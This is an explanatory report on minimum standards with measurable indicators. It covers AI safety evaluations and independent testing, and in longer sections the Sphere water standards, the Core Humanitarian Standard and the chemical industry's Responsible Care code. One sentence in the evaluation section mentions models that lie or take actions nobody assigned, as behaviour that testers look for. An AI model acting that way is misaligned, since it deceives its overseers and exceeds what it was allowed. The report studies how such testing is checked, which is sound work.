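# Minimum standards with measurable indicators, and their use in AI safety evaluation

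## What a minimum standard with indicators contains

A minimum standard is a written requirement that sets the lowest acceptable level of practice. In some fields, each requirement comes with an indicator. This is an observable sign, often a number or a yes/no question, that anyone can use to check whether an organisation has met the requirement. Aid agencies have used standards with indicators since the late 1990s, and the chemical industry and medical journals have comparable documents. More recently, several groups have begun to write minimum standards for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for the tests that developers and outsiders use to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

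Minimum standards with measurable indicators address a gap in what readers can learn about AI safety tests. Two AI developers can make similar announcements that they tested a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack. One may have run an automated set of questions over two days, while the other may have hired specialists who worked with the model for a month with its safeguards off. Developers usually publish a fuller document with a new model, called a model report, system card or model card, but its level of detail varies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the risk-management commitments of twelve companies but left model reports out of the comparison, partly because their depth and detail differed even between models from the same company.

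Testing by outsiders varies just as much. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research groups would assess its internal models and safety features, on different terms, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to. Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR will have "agreed access", which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower in scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire announced that it would have "deep access" but did not define the term. The article is openly critical, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of these terms come from the parties' own announcements. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;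 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on AI safety evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, but the tests vary significantly in quality and scope. The American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

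### What an AI safety evaluation is

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, in order to judge risk. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. If a model is good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

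The methods differ greatly in cost. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account that the British government's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, covers four of them:

- Automated question sets, which a second model marks against rubrics that experts have written.
- Agent tests, in which the model gets tools and must complete a task of many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text (a "flag") in a target computer system.
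- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and probe its abilities and its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine.

Institutes also use terms differently. The British account uses "red teaming" to mean testing both abilities and safeguards, while Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) uses it to mean safeguard testing.

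UK AISI sorted its testing into tiers by effort. The lightest tier was automated tests that took a few days, and staff had low confidence that these showed the most a model could do. A standard round added manual work and some red teaming, and took one to two weeks. The most thorough tier took several weeks, and the institute reserved it for large jumps in capability or worrying earlier findings. Outside evaluators often don't have time for that tier. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they commonly receive 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

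Developers do most testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Third-party evaluators do the rest. These are organisations, including nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes, that test a system or a developer's practices and are not part of that developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide.

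### The parts of a codified standard

The clearest model of the form comes from disaster relief. Sphere, a humanitarian standards project, publishes a handbook in which every standard consists of a universal statement followed by key actions, key indicators and guidance notes. The statement sets the requirement and is deliberately general. For example, one standard is that people should have "equitable and affordable access to a sufficient quantity of safe water". Nobody could check whether a requirement that general had been met without the indicators. Sphere writes in *What are key indicators?* that without them the standards would be "little more than statements of good intent".

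A threshold is the value against which an indicator is compared. The best-known one in the handbook is 15 litres of water per person per day. In its *Standards vs. Targets Learning Activity Guide for Trainers* (2022), Sphere India warns aid workers not to confuse the general standard with the number. The standard applies in every context, while a missed number may signal a problem and must be interpreted in context. For the same reason, Sphere (2025) advises agencies that cannot reach a minimum to understand and explain why.

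Guidance notes supply the information that a short requirement leaves out. The remaining part, the means of verification, specifies where the evidence comes from and who checks it. In aid work, for example, an entry for the crude mortality rate gives the formula (deaths divided by the product of the population at risk and the length of the period) and lists a survey or a surveillance system as the source. Organizations may assess themselves, or an outsider may audit or certify them.

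AI developers and institutes also use "threshold" in another sense. UK AISI uses "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability that indicates potentially severe risk and should trigger protective action. In a minimum standard, by contrast, a developer meets the requirement by reaching the indicator's threshold.

### An invented example

No AI body has issued the following standard in this form. It shows how the parts fit together.

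| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Report the uncertainty of each result. |
| Indicator | Number of runs and a confidence interval stated for each headline score. |
| Threshold | Both items appear for every headline score in the model report. |
| Guidance note | Say whether the interval concerns only the questions in the test or also similar questions outside it. Do not treat repeated runs of one task as independent. |
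| Means of verification | Someone outside the developer lists the headline scores and marks each item present or absent. |

The requirement makes sense because a score is an estimate. A language model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that fixing the random draw is difficult on shared cloud machines. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two need different calculations, so an interval that is right for one may be wrong for the other.

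Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, with one run per question. The evaluator can calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results, here 0.4, by the square root of 200, which gives about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. Another model's score of 84% may not reflect a real difference, but a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell.

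*ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, satisfies half of the indicator. It put 200 questions to each of 15 models three times and reported the mean and standard deviation across the three runs. This gives the number of runs, but the standard deviation measures only how much the score varies when the test is repeated, and leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks, five times each, and reported 90% intervals. Its main comparison rests on 55 runs per model, drawn from only eleven task settings, which the paper calls worlds. Treating those runs as independent would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be. When calculated correctly, the intervals of all the models overlap, and the paper limits its claims accordingly. A checker who only confirmed that an interval was present would have passed either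 calculation. The guidance note is meant to prevent this error, but catching it takes a checker who knows some statistics.

### Process and outcome

The invented indicator is a process indicator because it measures what the evaluators did, whereas an outcome indicator measures the result. Guidance from the WASH Cluster, which coordinates water and sanitation aid, contrasts the number of latrines built (which it calls an output indicator) with the percentage of affected people who have access to improved sanitation. A camp can have many latrines that few people can reach. In AI, a similar pair might be whether a developer tested its safeguards and how often those safeguards failed.

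Outcome indicators are closer to what people care about, but in AI a weaker test makes a model look safer, so a developer who must show a score below some ceiling has little reason to test hard. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and small losses of effort add up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) includes an illustrative calculation with nine factors in a test, among them the model's reasoning setting and the software around it. If each factor preserves 95% of the model's capability, the test captures 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%. At 90% each, it captures 39%. The calculation assumes that the factors act independently, which the paper calls a simplification, since in real use one can compensate for another. Behaviour is also hard to capture in one figure. In November 2026, according to Business Standard, Anthropic argued that refusal rates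 and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real-world use.

Process indicators avoid that incentive, and they suit a reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which aims to let third parties assess tests for dangerous capabilities. But they can be abused in a different way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to summarise how completely developers report their tests, warns that a developer may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, when the score measures only the documentation. The paper calls this "safetywashing".

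### Uptake and compliance

Uptake is the number of organisations that say they follow a standard, or that a funder or regulator tells to follow it. Compliance is how far those organisations meet its requirements when somebody checks. Uptake figures are easy to collect, and sponsors tend to advertise them rather than compliance figures.

The executive director of the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, issued a circular that imposed minimum monitoring requirements on country offices. WFP tracks compliance with a performance indicator, the percentage of country offices that meet the requirements.

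AI has more figures of the first kind, and some of them do not even measure uptake. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026 from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The signatories are researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, but most of the conditions apply to the companies that build the most capable models. The number of signatures therefore shows support for the conditions, not whether any company has adopted or met them.

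### How a voluntary document gains force

The open letter relies on peer pressure, the mildest means of enforcement. Some of its conditions are that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Each could become a yes/no question, although "significant" would first need a threshold. In mid-September Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. People who think this arrangement falls short of the letter's conditions can object in public, but the letter gives them no further power.

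Publishing scores also lets readers compare companies. An outsider grades each company against the same criteria, and the low scorers have to explain their results to customers, staff and reporters. The companies don't have to consent, but the graders see only what the companies disclose.

Funders and journals can go further because they control funding and publication. United Nations agencies require their partners in aid work to use the Sphere standards, and a journal can refuse a paper whose authors have not completed a checklist. A trade association can expel a member, but this is an effective penalty only if the member values its membership.

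Certification gives a company that passes a check a document to show buyers. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* covers three schemes that the British Standards Institution announced in October 2026. One awards a certificate and a "Mark of Trust" to companies that manage the risks of a particular AI product well. This is a narrower claim than certifying that the product is safe. UK AISI thought the science was too young to support safety certificates when it wrote its account.

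The strongest route is for a law to refer to the standard. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a third-party assessment before they may enter the market, so a company that fails can lose sales. The law then has to settle who is qualified to do the assessment. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this question and wrote it up in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It is hard to find assessors who are both expert and independent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to evaluate AI systems will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the American digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment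 could protect AI companies more than people.

The same questions therefore apply to a relief handbook, a chemical industry programme and a code for AI developers. Who drafted the document, and what evidence did they use to choose its requirements and thresholds? Which organisations adopted it, and did they do so freely or because a funder or regulator told them to? Who checks whether they comply, and what can they see? What does an organisation lose if it does not comply?

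## The Sphere Handbook and the Core Humanitarian Standard in aid work

In 1997 a group of aid organisations and the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement started the Sphere Project to set out the minimum that people should receive after a disaster or during a war. Until the 1990s many people had assumed that relief work was good in itself, according to *Does the Humanitarian Sector Use Evidence-informed Standards?* (Frison, Smith and Blanchet, 2018). Critics then began to ask whether programmes worked and whether they wasted money. The founders responded with a voluntary code, based on the belief that people hit by disaster or conflict have a right to life with dignity, and therefore a right to assistance (Sphere, 2018).

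The Sphere Handbook has been in use for almost three decades, and the other major aid handbooks take their principles from it. A newer companion standard, the Core Humanitarian Standard, covers how an aid organisation conducts itself. Outsiders can audit an organisation against the Core Humanitarian Standard, but nobody routinely audits relief operations against the Sphere indicators.

### Drafting by consultation

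The agencies piloted the handbook in 1998 and published editions in 2000, 2004, 2011 and 2018. ENN, a network for people who work on nutrition in emergencies, announced that six specialists and the project office would spend a year collecting comments for the revision after the 2000 edition, mostly from agencies that used the handbook in the field. The consultations then grew. More than 650 experts from some 300 organisations worked on the 2011 edition, according to Scoop's *New Zealand launch of the Sphere Handbook 2011 edition*. For the 2018 edition, 190 organisations sent almost 4,500 online comments, and more than 1,400 people attended 60 meetings in 40 countries.

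Staff from aid agencies wrote the 2018 chapters. Sphere found them through the organisations on its board and their networks, and Sphere (2019) records that the writers' employers kept paying them while they wrote. The water chapter's two authors worked for Norwegian Church Aid and Oxfam. This arrangement kept drafting costs low and brought in people with field experience. It also gave the agencies a large part in choosing the indicators that would measure their own work.

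The revisers published a first draft in the spring of 2017 and took comments until the end of June. Aninia Nadig, who managed Sphere's advocacy and networks, described the process that summer in *Up to standard?*, a webinar held by ALNAP, a learning network for aid agencies. Sphere had asked people to attach evidence to their comments. Some sent documents, though "not mountains" of them, and others at least explained why they wanted a change, which Nadig considered partial evidence. Sphere also had the authors record their decisions so that readers could later find out why a passage had changed.

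Sphere includes a quantitative minimum only where the sector agrees on one. The handbook's thresholds are therefore figures that practitioners accepted, and they may or may not be supported by studies.

Sphere is preparing a new edition, but the 2018 text is still current. In a brochure, Sphere announced that work on the "6th edition" would start in 2025. The 2018 handbook calls itself the fourth, so the new count presumably includes the 1998 pilot. Sphere's executive director, William Anderson, wants the next version to be more agile, digital and "community-fed", according to Sphere's *2025 Q2 roundup* (2025). To help achieve this, Sphere has an agreement with People-First Impact Method, a group that interviews people in crisis-affected communities. The group has added open-ended questions to its interviews, and Sphere (2025) promises to use the answers in the revision. The shortened handbook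 that Sphere (2026) published for easier reading abridges the 2018 edition.

Funding may determine how quickly the new edition appears. For *Governing Humanitarian Standards*, Stork (2025) interviewed people responsible for seven of the nine international aid standards in March and April 2025, just after the United States had ordered aid projects to stop work. Almost all of them had trouble paying for upkeep. Sphere is one of the more stable organisations, with a legal identity in Switzerland, a paid secretariat and a board elected by about 60 member organisations. Other standards depend on one or two people who maintain them alongside their regular jobs. The network that hosted the economic recovery standards closed, and they are now just an online handbook and a discussion forum. The standards for crop-related aid were published in 2022 with an American grant, and the project paused when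 the grant ended.

Donors fund the launch of a standard more readily than its maintenance, and an indicator that nobody revises goes out of date. Stork puts the revision cycle of the better-supported handbooks at five to ten years. That may be tolerable for litres of water, since the amount people need does not change much.

### The water standard, layer by layer

The handbook's first water supply standard shows how its four layers fit together.

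| Layer | What it contains for water supply |
|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone can get enough safe water for drinking and household use, on fair terms and at a price they can afford. |
| Key actions | Choose suitable sources. Work out how much water people need and how to deliver it. Drain the places where people wash and cook. |
| Key indicators | Water used: at least 15 litres per person per day. People per tap: at most 250. Distance from home to the nearest water point: under 500 metres. Queue: under 30 minutes. Cost: 5% of household income or less. |
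| Guidance notes | When 15 litres is the wrong amount, how to measure water use, and how to handle payment, drainage, bottled water and shared facilities. |

The key actions are suggestions, and an agency picks those that suit its situation. Sphere tells agencies to use different indicators in different ways. Some are yes-or-no checks, such as whether an agency used a standardised protocol to analyse food security. For others, such as the share of households that store water in clean, covered containers, the agency measures a starting point, agrees a target with its partners and tracks the change. The ideal share is 100%, but agencies aren't expected to reach it in the first week. A few indicators have a fixed minimum, such as measles vaccination for 95% of children between six months and 15 years old, and the standard is not met if coverage is lower.

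The figure of 15 litres matches a breakdown in the guidance notes. A person needs 2.5 to 3 litres of water a day for drinking and food, 2 to 6 litres for hygiene and 3 to 6 litres for basic cooking, depending on the climate, the type of food and local customs. These add up to between 7.5 and 15 litres, so the minimum for ordinary use is the top of the range for basic needs, and 7.5 litres is closer to bare survival.

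The tap indicator shows why several indicators are needed. Its limit of 250 people per tap assumes a flow of 7.5 litres a minute for about eight hours a day. That is 3,600 litres a day, or 14.4 litres per person, so a camp could meet the tap indicator exactly and still miss the 15-litre minimum, even if no water is spilled. The same calculation gives 15 litres per person for an open well with 400 users and a little over 16 for a hand pump with 500. Sphere warns that these ratios do not guarantee the minimum quantity or fair access.

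### A camp that falls short

Suppose an agency delivers 112,000 litres of water a day to a camp of 10,000 people. That is an average of 11.2 litres each, 3.8 litres below the 15-litre indicator. To meet the indicator, the agency would need to deliver another 38,000 litres a day, about a third more than it does now.

Sphere tells agencies not to rely on that division, because the indicator concerns the water people use and the division gives only the water that arrives. Some of it may leak, or people from a nearby village may fill their containers at the same taps. If 1,000 villagers do so and take equal shares, each person gets 10.2 litres. The average can also hide an unfair distribution. If the half of the camp nearest the taps gets 15 litres each and the other half gets 7.4, the average is still 11.2. The agency should therefore survey households, watch how people collect water, hold discussions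 with them, and compare the findings with the water system's records.

The camp also needs 40 taps, at one for every 250 people. If they all ran at once at the assumed rate, the day's supply would run out in a little over six hours, and people who came later would get no water. More taps would shorten the queues but add no water, so the agency has to look for a better source, more trucks or a bigger pump.

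The agency must then judge how serious the shortfall is. In the acute phase of a drought, 7.5 litres may be appropriate for a short time, so 11.2 would be a fair result. If people will live in the camp for years, even 15 litres is too little. In a city in a middle-income country, the minimum for health and dignity may be 50 litres. The agency should compare the amount it supplies with local rates of water-related illness and death, and agree a common minimum with the other organisations working on water in the area.

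If the agreed minimum stays at 15 litres, Sphere sets out what to do about the gap:

- Find out why the camp is short of water, and explain the gap and what has to change.
- Assess what the shortage does to people's health and safety, and work with them and with other agencies to limit the harm.
- Publish the shortfall widely, and use it to argue for more money or better access.
- Reach the minimum as soon as possible.

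Any proposal to lower the minimum needs careful thought and the agreement of the other agencies. If agencies can't supply both enough water and clean enough water, the Sphere Handbook gives priority to quantity, because even water of middling quality prevents dehydration and helps prevent diarrhoea.

An agency that did all of this could say it was following the handbook even if its camp got only three-quarters of the water the indicator specifies. The Sphere Handbook states that conforming to the standards does not mean meeting every indicator, since war, politics or a lack of access can put a minimum out of reach. The duty to explain the gap distinguishes an agency that tried and failed from one that did not try. But the code is voluntary, so Sphere does not penalize an agency that skips the explanation.

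### The evidence behind the indicators

Aid workers who use the handbook tend to assume that its numbers come from research. Severine Frison, James Smith and Karl Blanchet of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine tested this assumption on the 2011 edition, in time for the 2018 revision. They examined the 48 standards and 159 indicators in the chapters on water and sanitation, food and nutrition, and health, excluding the part on health systems.

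They first assessed the indicators as measuring tools using the SMART criteria, a common checklist that says an indicator should be specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. They also took the "R" to mean realistic, because many indicators required that "all users" have something "at all times", which an agency could rarely achieve outside a small, well-organised camp.

Only two of the 159 indicators met all five criteria. This overstates the problem, because the other 157 all failed the time criterion, either alone or along with others. They did not say when an agency should take the measurement. When the team dropped that criterion, 97 indicators (61%) passed. Health had the highest pass rate at 82%, compared with 57% for food and nutrition and 52% for water and sanitation. Some of the 97 passed only with the help of the guidance notes or appendices. The remaining 62 were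 incomplete measures even by the easier test.

The second question was whether research supported the indicators. The team used an existing set of systematic reviews, which covered studies of health programmes in humanitarian crises published between 1980 and 2015. They matched each study to any standard or indicator it bore on. The yield was small:

| Chapter | Indicators | Indicators with some support | Supporting studies |
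|---|---|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 58 | 3 | 4 |
| Food and nutrition | 63 | 7 | 8 |
| Health | 38 | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 159 | 14 | 33 |

Even these 14 indicators had only partial support. One study linked handing out soap to less diarrhoea, but the indicator covered a whole package of hygiene items. Another study looked at providing buckets but did not specify how many or how big. Several studies showed that vaccinating children in a crisis does good, but none provided evidence for the threshold, the share of children an agency should reach.

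The counts don't show that the other 145 indicators are wrong. The reviews included only published, quantitative studies from crisis settings in low- and middle-income countries, so they left out research from stable places, including some that had informed the handbook. They also did not cover food security as a topic. Some facts, such as that drinking sewage makes people ill, don't need to be tested in a refugee camp. Frison and colleagues also defined evidence more narrowly than Sphere, which counts expert opinion and agreement across the sector.

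A reader of the 2011 handbook could not tell which numbers came from studies, which from expert consensus and which from common sense. The team asked Sphere to label each indicator with its origin. They also wanted fewer, better-defined indicators, and proposed turning those that nobody could measure into "principles". Some people had defended the unmeasurable indicators, arguing that the issues would otherwise be overlooked. Relabelling them would keep the issues in the handbook without implying that anyone could measure them.

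PreventionWeb's *A wake-up call for water supply* says it is "practically impossible" to find the origin of the common guideline of 20 litres of water a day, about a bucketful. It suggests that the figure probably owes more to what people can carry home from a shared source than to what they need for good health. The article is about water supply in general, not Sphere's 15 litres, but it shows how a practical limit can become a guideline.

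In a companion survey of 355 aid professionals, however, over 70% agreed that the handbook was useful for monitoring projects and likely to improve the quality of aid. This is good evidence of demand for the handbook but weaker evidence that it improves aid, because respondents gave their opinions and nobody compared projects that used the handbook with projects that did not.

### Whether one number can fit every emergency

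The handbook drew objections from its first edition onwards, and the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières was among the best-known critics. Critics argued that "one size does not fit all", because many emergencies call for an adaptive and creative response, which a fixed list of quantities may discourage. They also thought that emphasising technical standards pushed aside other concerns, above all protecting people from violence and holding agencies accountable to those they serve. For example, a camp can meet every water indicator even if armed men control the taps. Frison and colleagues judge that the 2004 and 2011 editions tackled these criticisms with "debatable success".

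Sphere replies that the number is separate from the standard and should change with the place and the phase of the crisis. The 2018 handbook supports this with the range from 7.5 to 50 litres. It also opens with chapters on rights, protection and accountability, and warns that people who read only a technical chapter may miss essential parts of the standards. The water chapter, for example, notes that long queues raise the risk of violence at the tap.

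The layout of earlier editions had made this reply hard to believe. In an earlier edition of Sphere's *Water supply standard 1*, the indicator itself stated that average use was "at least 15 litres per person per day". Nadig told the 2017 webinar that this gave readers the impression that they absolutely had to strive for 15 litres. The revisers planned to have the indicator refer to adequate amounts of water and to move the number to a "minimum requirement" with an explanation. In the published edition, the indicator is the average volume of water that people use. The next line gives the 15 litres, followed by an instruction to set the quantity according to context and phase.

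This probably does not solve the problem, because people often repeat a number without its explanation. Nadig said in the same talk that users often did not read the guidance notes, although she considered them one of the richest parts of the handbook. These notes contain the warning against dividing deliveries by population, as well as the figures of 7.5 litres for a drought and 50 for a city. The front matter of the 2026 short version asks anyone who plans to use its numerical indicators to consult the full handbook first, but an aid worker in the first days of an earthquake response may well not do so.

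If each agency may choose its own number, an outsider who finds 11.2 litres in a camp cannot tell whether the agency has failed or adapted. Under Sphere's safeguard, agencies should agree on changes together and publish the shortfall. This discourages an agency from quietly lowering its target, but only if the others in the area object.

The United Nations refugee agency instead set different thresholds for each phase of a crisis. UNHCR (2020) set a target of 15 litres during an emergency and 20 litres afterwards. The longest permitted walk to a water point falls from 500 metres to 200, and the number of people per hand pump from 500 to 250. A camp manager can see in advance which number applies in each phase. UNHCR still allows adaptation to local conditions or national standards, but the thresholds already partly address the critics' point about context. This seems the better approach when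 the main differences between situations are known beforehand. It works less well for unexpected differences, which are common in emergencies.

Sphere's own director, Anderson, made a version of the critics' argument in a 2025 interview titled *Standards Without Listening Are Just Control*. Anderson called for accountability to centre on people's dignity instead of procedures.

### Who uses the handbook, and who checks

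The handbook is widely used. UNICEF's *Core Commitments for Children* cites Sphere as the source of its water target, which starts at 7.5 litres for survival and rises to at least 15. UNHCR's emergency target is also 15 litres. Governments, armies, private companies and local organisations use the handbook too. Stork cites a 2023 review of donors' documents, carried out for Sphere and its partner standards. The review covered the European Commission and the aid agencies of the United States, Britain, Germany, Sweden and several other countries. Donors and governments had stated that agreed standards help make aid more effective.

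Support of that kind is weaker than enforcement. Donors have real power when they make a standard a condition of their grants, because agencies then train their staff and plan their budgets around it. Stork says this also benefits the standard, because trained staff ask for updates that keep the handbook current. He argues that donors who require or encourage adherence should also pay the organisations that maintain the standards.

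In its brochure, Sphere lists 59,000 downloads a year from its website, 22,000 devices with the app for the aid standards and 35,000 handbooks printed since 2018. It also says that hundreds of thousands of crisis responders use the standards every day. These figures measure Sphere's reach, but not how much water a camp received or whether the agency there explained a shortfall.

Compliance is harder to measure, partly because of the quality of the indicators. People comparing camps must count the same thing in the same way. In 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to make this possible by choosing 50 priority indicators from the handbook and giving each a definition, a numerator, a denominator and a method of measurement. The project was later dropped. Frison and colleagues regretted this and recommended that Sphere produce a similar compendium.

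UNHCR shows that an organisation can check compliance if it decides on the method first. Its 2020 document names a means of verification next to each target. For water, a monthly report card gives the average number of litres available per person, and an annual household survey gives the average that people collect. In the invented camp, the report card would show 11.2 litres. If the survey showed 9, the managers would know that more than two litres per person are lost between the delivery and the home. They could then look for leaks, missing containers or people who cannot reach the taps. The document names mapping as the way to check the distance to a water point.

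This routine depends on an agency that runs or oversees the camps and can ask for the figures every month. Sphere, by contrast, publishes a handbook that anyone may use without having to report back. Stork advises the people who run aid standards to set up simple monitoring, for example by collecting feedback from each organisation that uses a standard, and to document whether the standards improve results. This was still a recommendation in 2025, 28 years after the project began, which suggests that the drafters get little systematic information back.

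The missing feedback also makes the thresholds harder to correct. If most camps in a certain kind of emergency reached 15 litres and people there still fell ill from too little water, the threshold would be too low. If healthy camps regularly managed on 12, it might be too high. Comparable results from many camps would let the revisers adjust the figure. Without those results, the revisers rely on consultation and carry the numbers over from the previous edition.

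### The Core Humanitarian Standard

The Core Humanitarian Standard turns from the camp to the organisation. Three bodies share its copyright: Sphere, the CHS Alliance, which is a membership body for aid organisations, and Groupe URD, a French research group. It replaced the general standards in Sphere's older editions and now forms one chapter of the handbook, though organisations also use it separately. In the wording that Sphere printed in 2018, it makes nine commitments to people affected by a crisis:

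1. They receive assistance that suits their needs.
2. They get it at the right time.
3. It does not harm them, and leaves them better prepared and less at risk.
4. They know their rights, have access to information and take part in decisions.
5. They can complain safely and get a response.
6. The agencies that help them coordinate their work.
7. The agencies learn from experience and improve.
8. Staff and volunteers are competent and well managed.
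9. The agencies use resources effectively, efficiently and ethically.

No commitment contains a quantity like the 15 litres. Each comes with performance indicators, key actions and a list of the organisation's responsibilities, and the handbook adds monitoring questions, most of which can be answered yes or no. For instance, a monitor asks whether the agency consulted the community about how people should be able to complain, and whether it records how long each complaint takes to resolve. Staff with the right skills and enough authority need to investigate complaints of sexual exploitation or abuse immediately.

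One set of questions covers what the agency does in the field, and the other covers its policies. Many of the policy questions include whether staff know about the policies. This guards against a common failure, in which an agency writes an excellent complaints policy at headquarters but never circulates it. An auditor who only read documents would pass that agency, but one who also talked to field staff and residents would discover that nobody in the camp knew how to complain.

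These are process indicators, which suit an audit because an organisation controls its own procedures but not the rainfall or the front line. An agency that cannot bring 15 litres of water per person per day to a besieged town can still tell people when the next delivery will come and answer their complaints.

The CHS Alliance built a scheme to verify whether organisations meet the commitments. An organisation can begin with a self-assessment, in which it gathers evidence from its documents, staff, partners and the communities it serves, and then scores itself. It can also ask an outside auditor to score it. To get and keep a certificate, it must also correct serious failings within a set time. The chemical industry has a similar arrangement. Under the scheme for the first edition of the standard, scores ran from 0 to 4. A 0 meant that the organisation was not working towards a requirement,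 a 3 that it fulfilled the requirement and a 4 that it went beyond it.

Because organisations are scored on a common scale, the CHS Alliance can pool their results and see where they are weakest as a group. In its accountability reports, the commitment on complaints has repeatedly scored lowest. Agencies find it easier to coordinate with one another than to give the people they serve a safe way to complain. Counts of handbooks or downloads could not have shown this, and neither could the Sphere indicators on their own, because no one collects Sphere results across organisations.

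However, the pooled scores probably overstate the sector's average performance, because verification is voluntary and organisations that expect a poor result have good reason to stay away. Self-assessment adds to this bias, although a frank organisation may score itself more harshly than an outsider would.

Use of the Core Humanitarian Standard is also much easier to claim than to verify. CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere, which own the standard, state in their *Second consultation summary report* (2024) on the latest revision that hundreds of organisations have used it and that it has brought fundamental shifts towards more accountable practice. The first claim is only about uptake, and the owners are not the most neutral judges of the standard's effects. Higher audit scores would not be enough to show that practice had improved, since organisations learn how to pass audits. Reports from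 people in the camps that their complaints were answered and that the aid changed as a result would be better evidence.

An audit of the organisation and a measurement in the camp can also lead to different conclusions. The agency in the invented example might score 3 on all nine commitments and still deliver 11.2 litres, while another might deliver 20 litres and ignore every complaint. A donor who saw only the certificate would prefer the first agency, but would choose the second if shown only the water figures. The first agency, however, can discover its mistakes through complaints. If half the camp is getting 7.4 litres, the residents at the far end will know long before the annual household survey, and they will report it within days if the complaints desk works.

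## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a code for chemical companies that the industry's American trade association adopted in 1989. Nobody has compared aid projects that use the Sphere Handbook with projects that don't, but researchers could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, because most chemical companies never joined and the United States government publishes the toxic emissions of individual plants every year. The main studies found no sign that members cut their pollution faster than non-members, and one found that joining made pollution worse.

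### Why the industry wrote a code

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A second leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Accidents at one company therefore harmed the rest of the industry, and even a careful company could do little about it alone.

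Chemical makers sell mostly to other manufacturers. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that people knew the risks of the industry's products but rarely saw the benefits. By 1980 Congress had passed the major environmental laws, and managers felt that government officials were running the industry. Nash suggests that codes like Responsible Care serve mainly to deflect regulation.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

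### What the codes asked of members

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship (responsibility for a product after it leaves the plant).

The codes' requirements had process indicators, but none set a threshold for performance. The pollution prevention code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. The distribution code required measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company decided what was appropriate.

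Each year, each member company assessed its own progress in putting the codes into practice, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. Companies could move at their own pace as long as they reported progress. At first, only the consultant who added up the results for the whole membership knew how any one company was doing.

The association tightened this arrangement slowly. In 1996 its board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full implementation. The board also began giving the names of lagging companies to a board committee, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and circulate the ranking among them.

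### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that plants release. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

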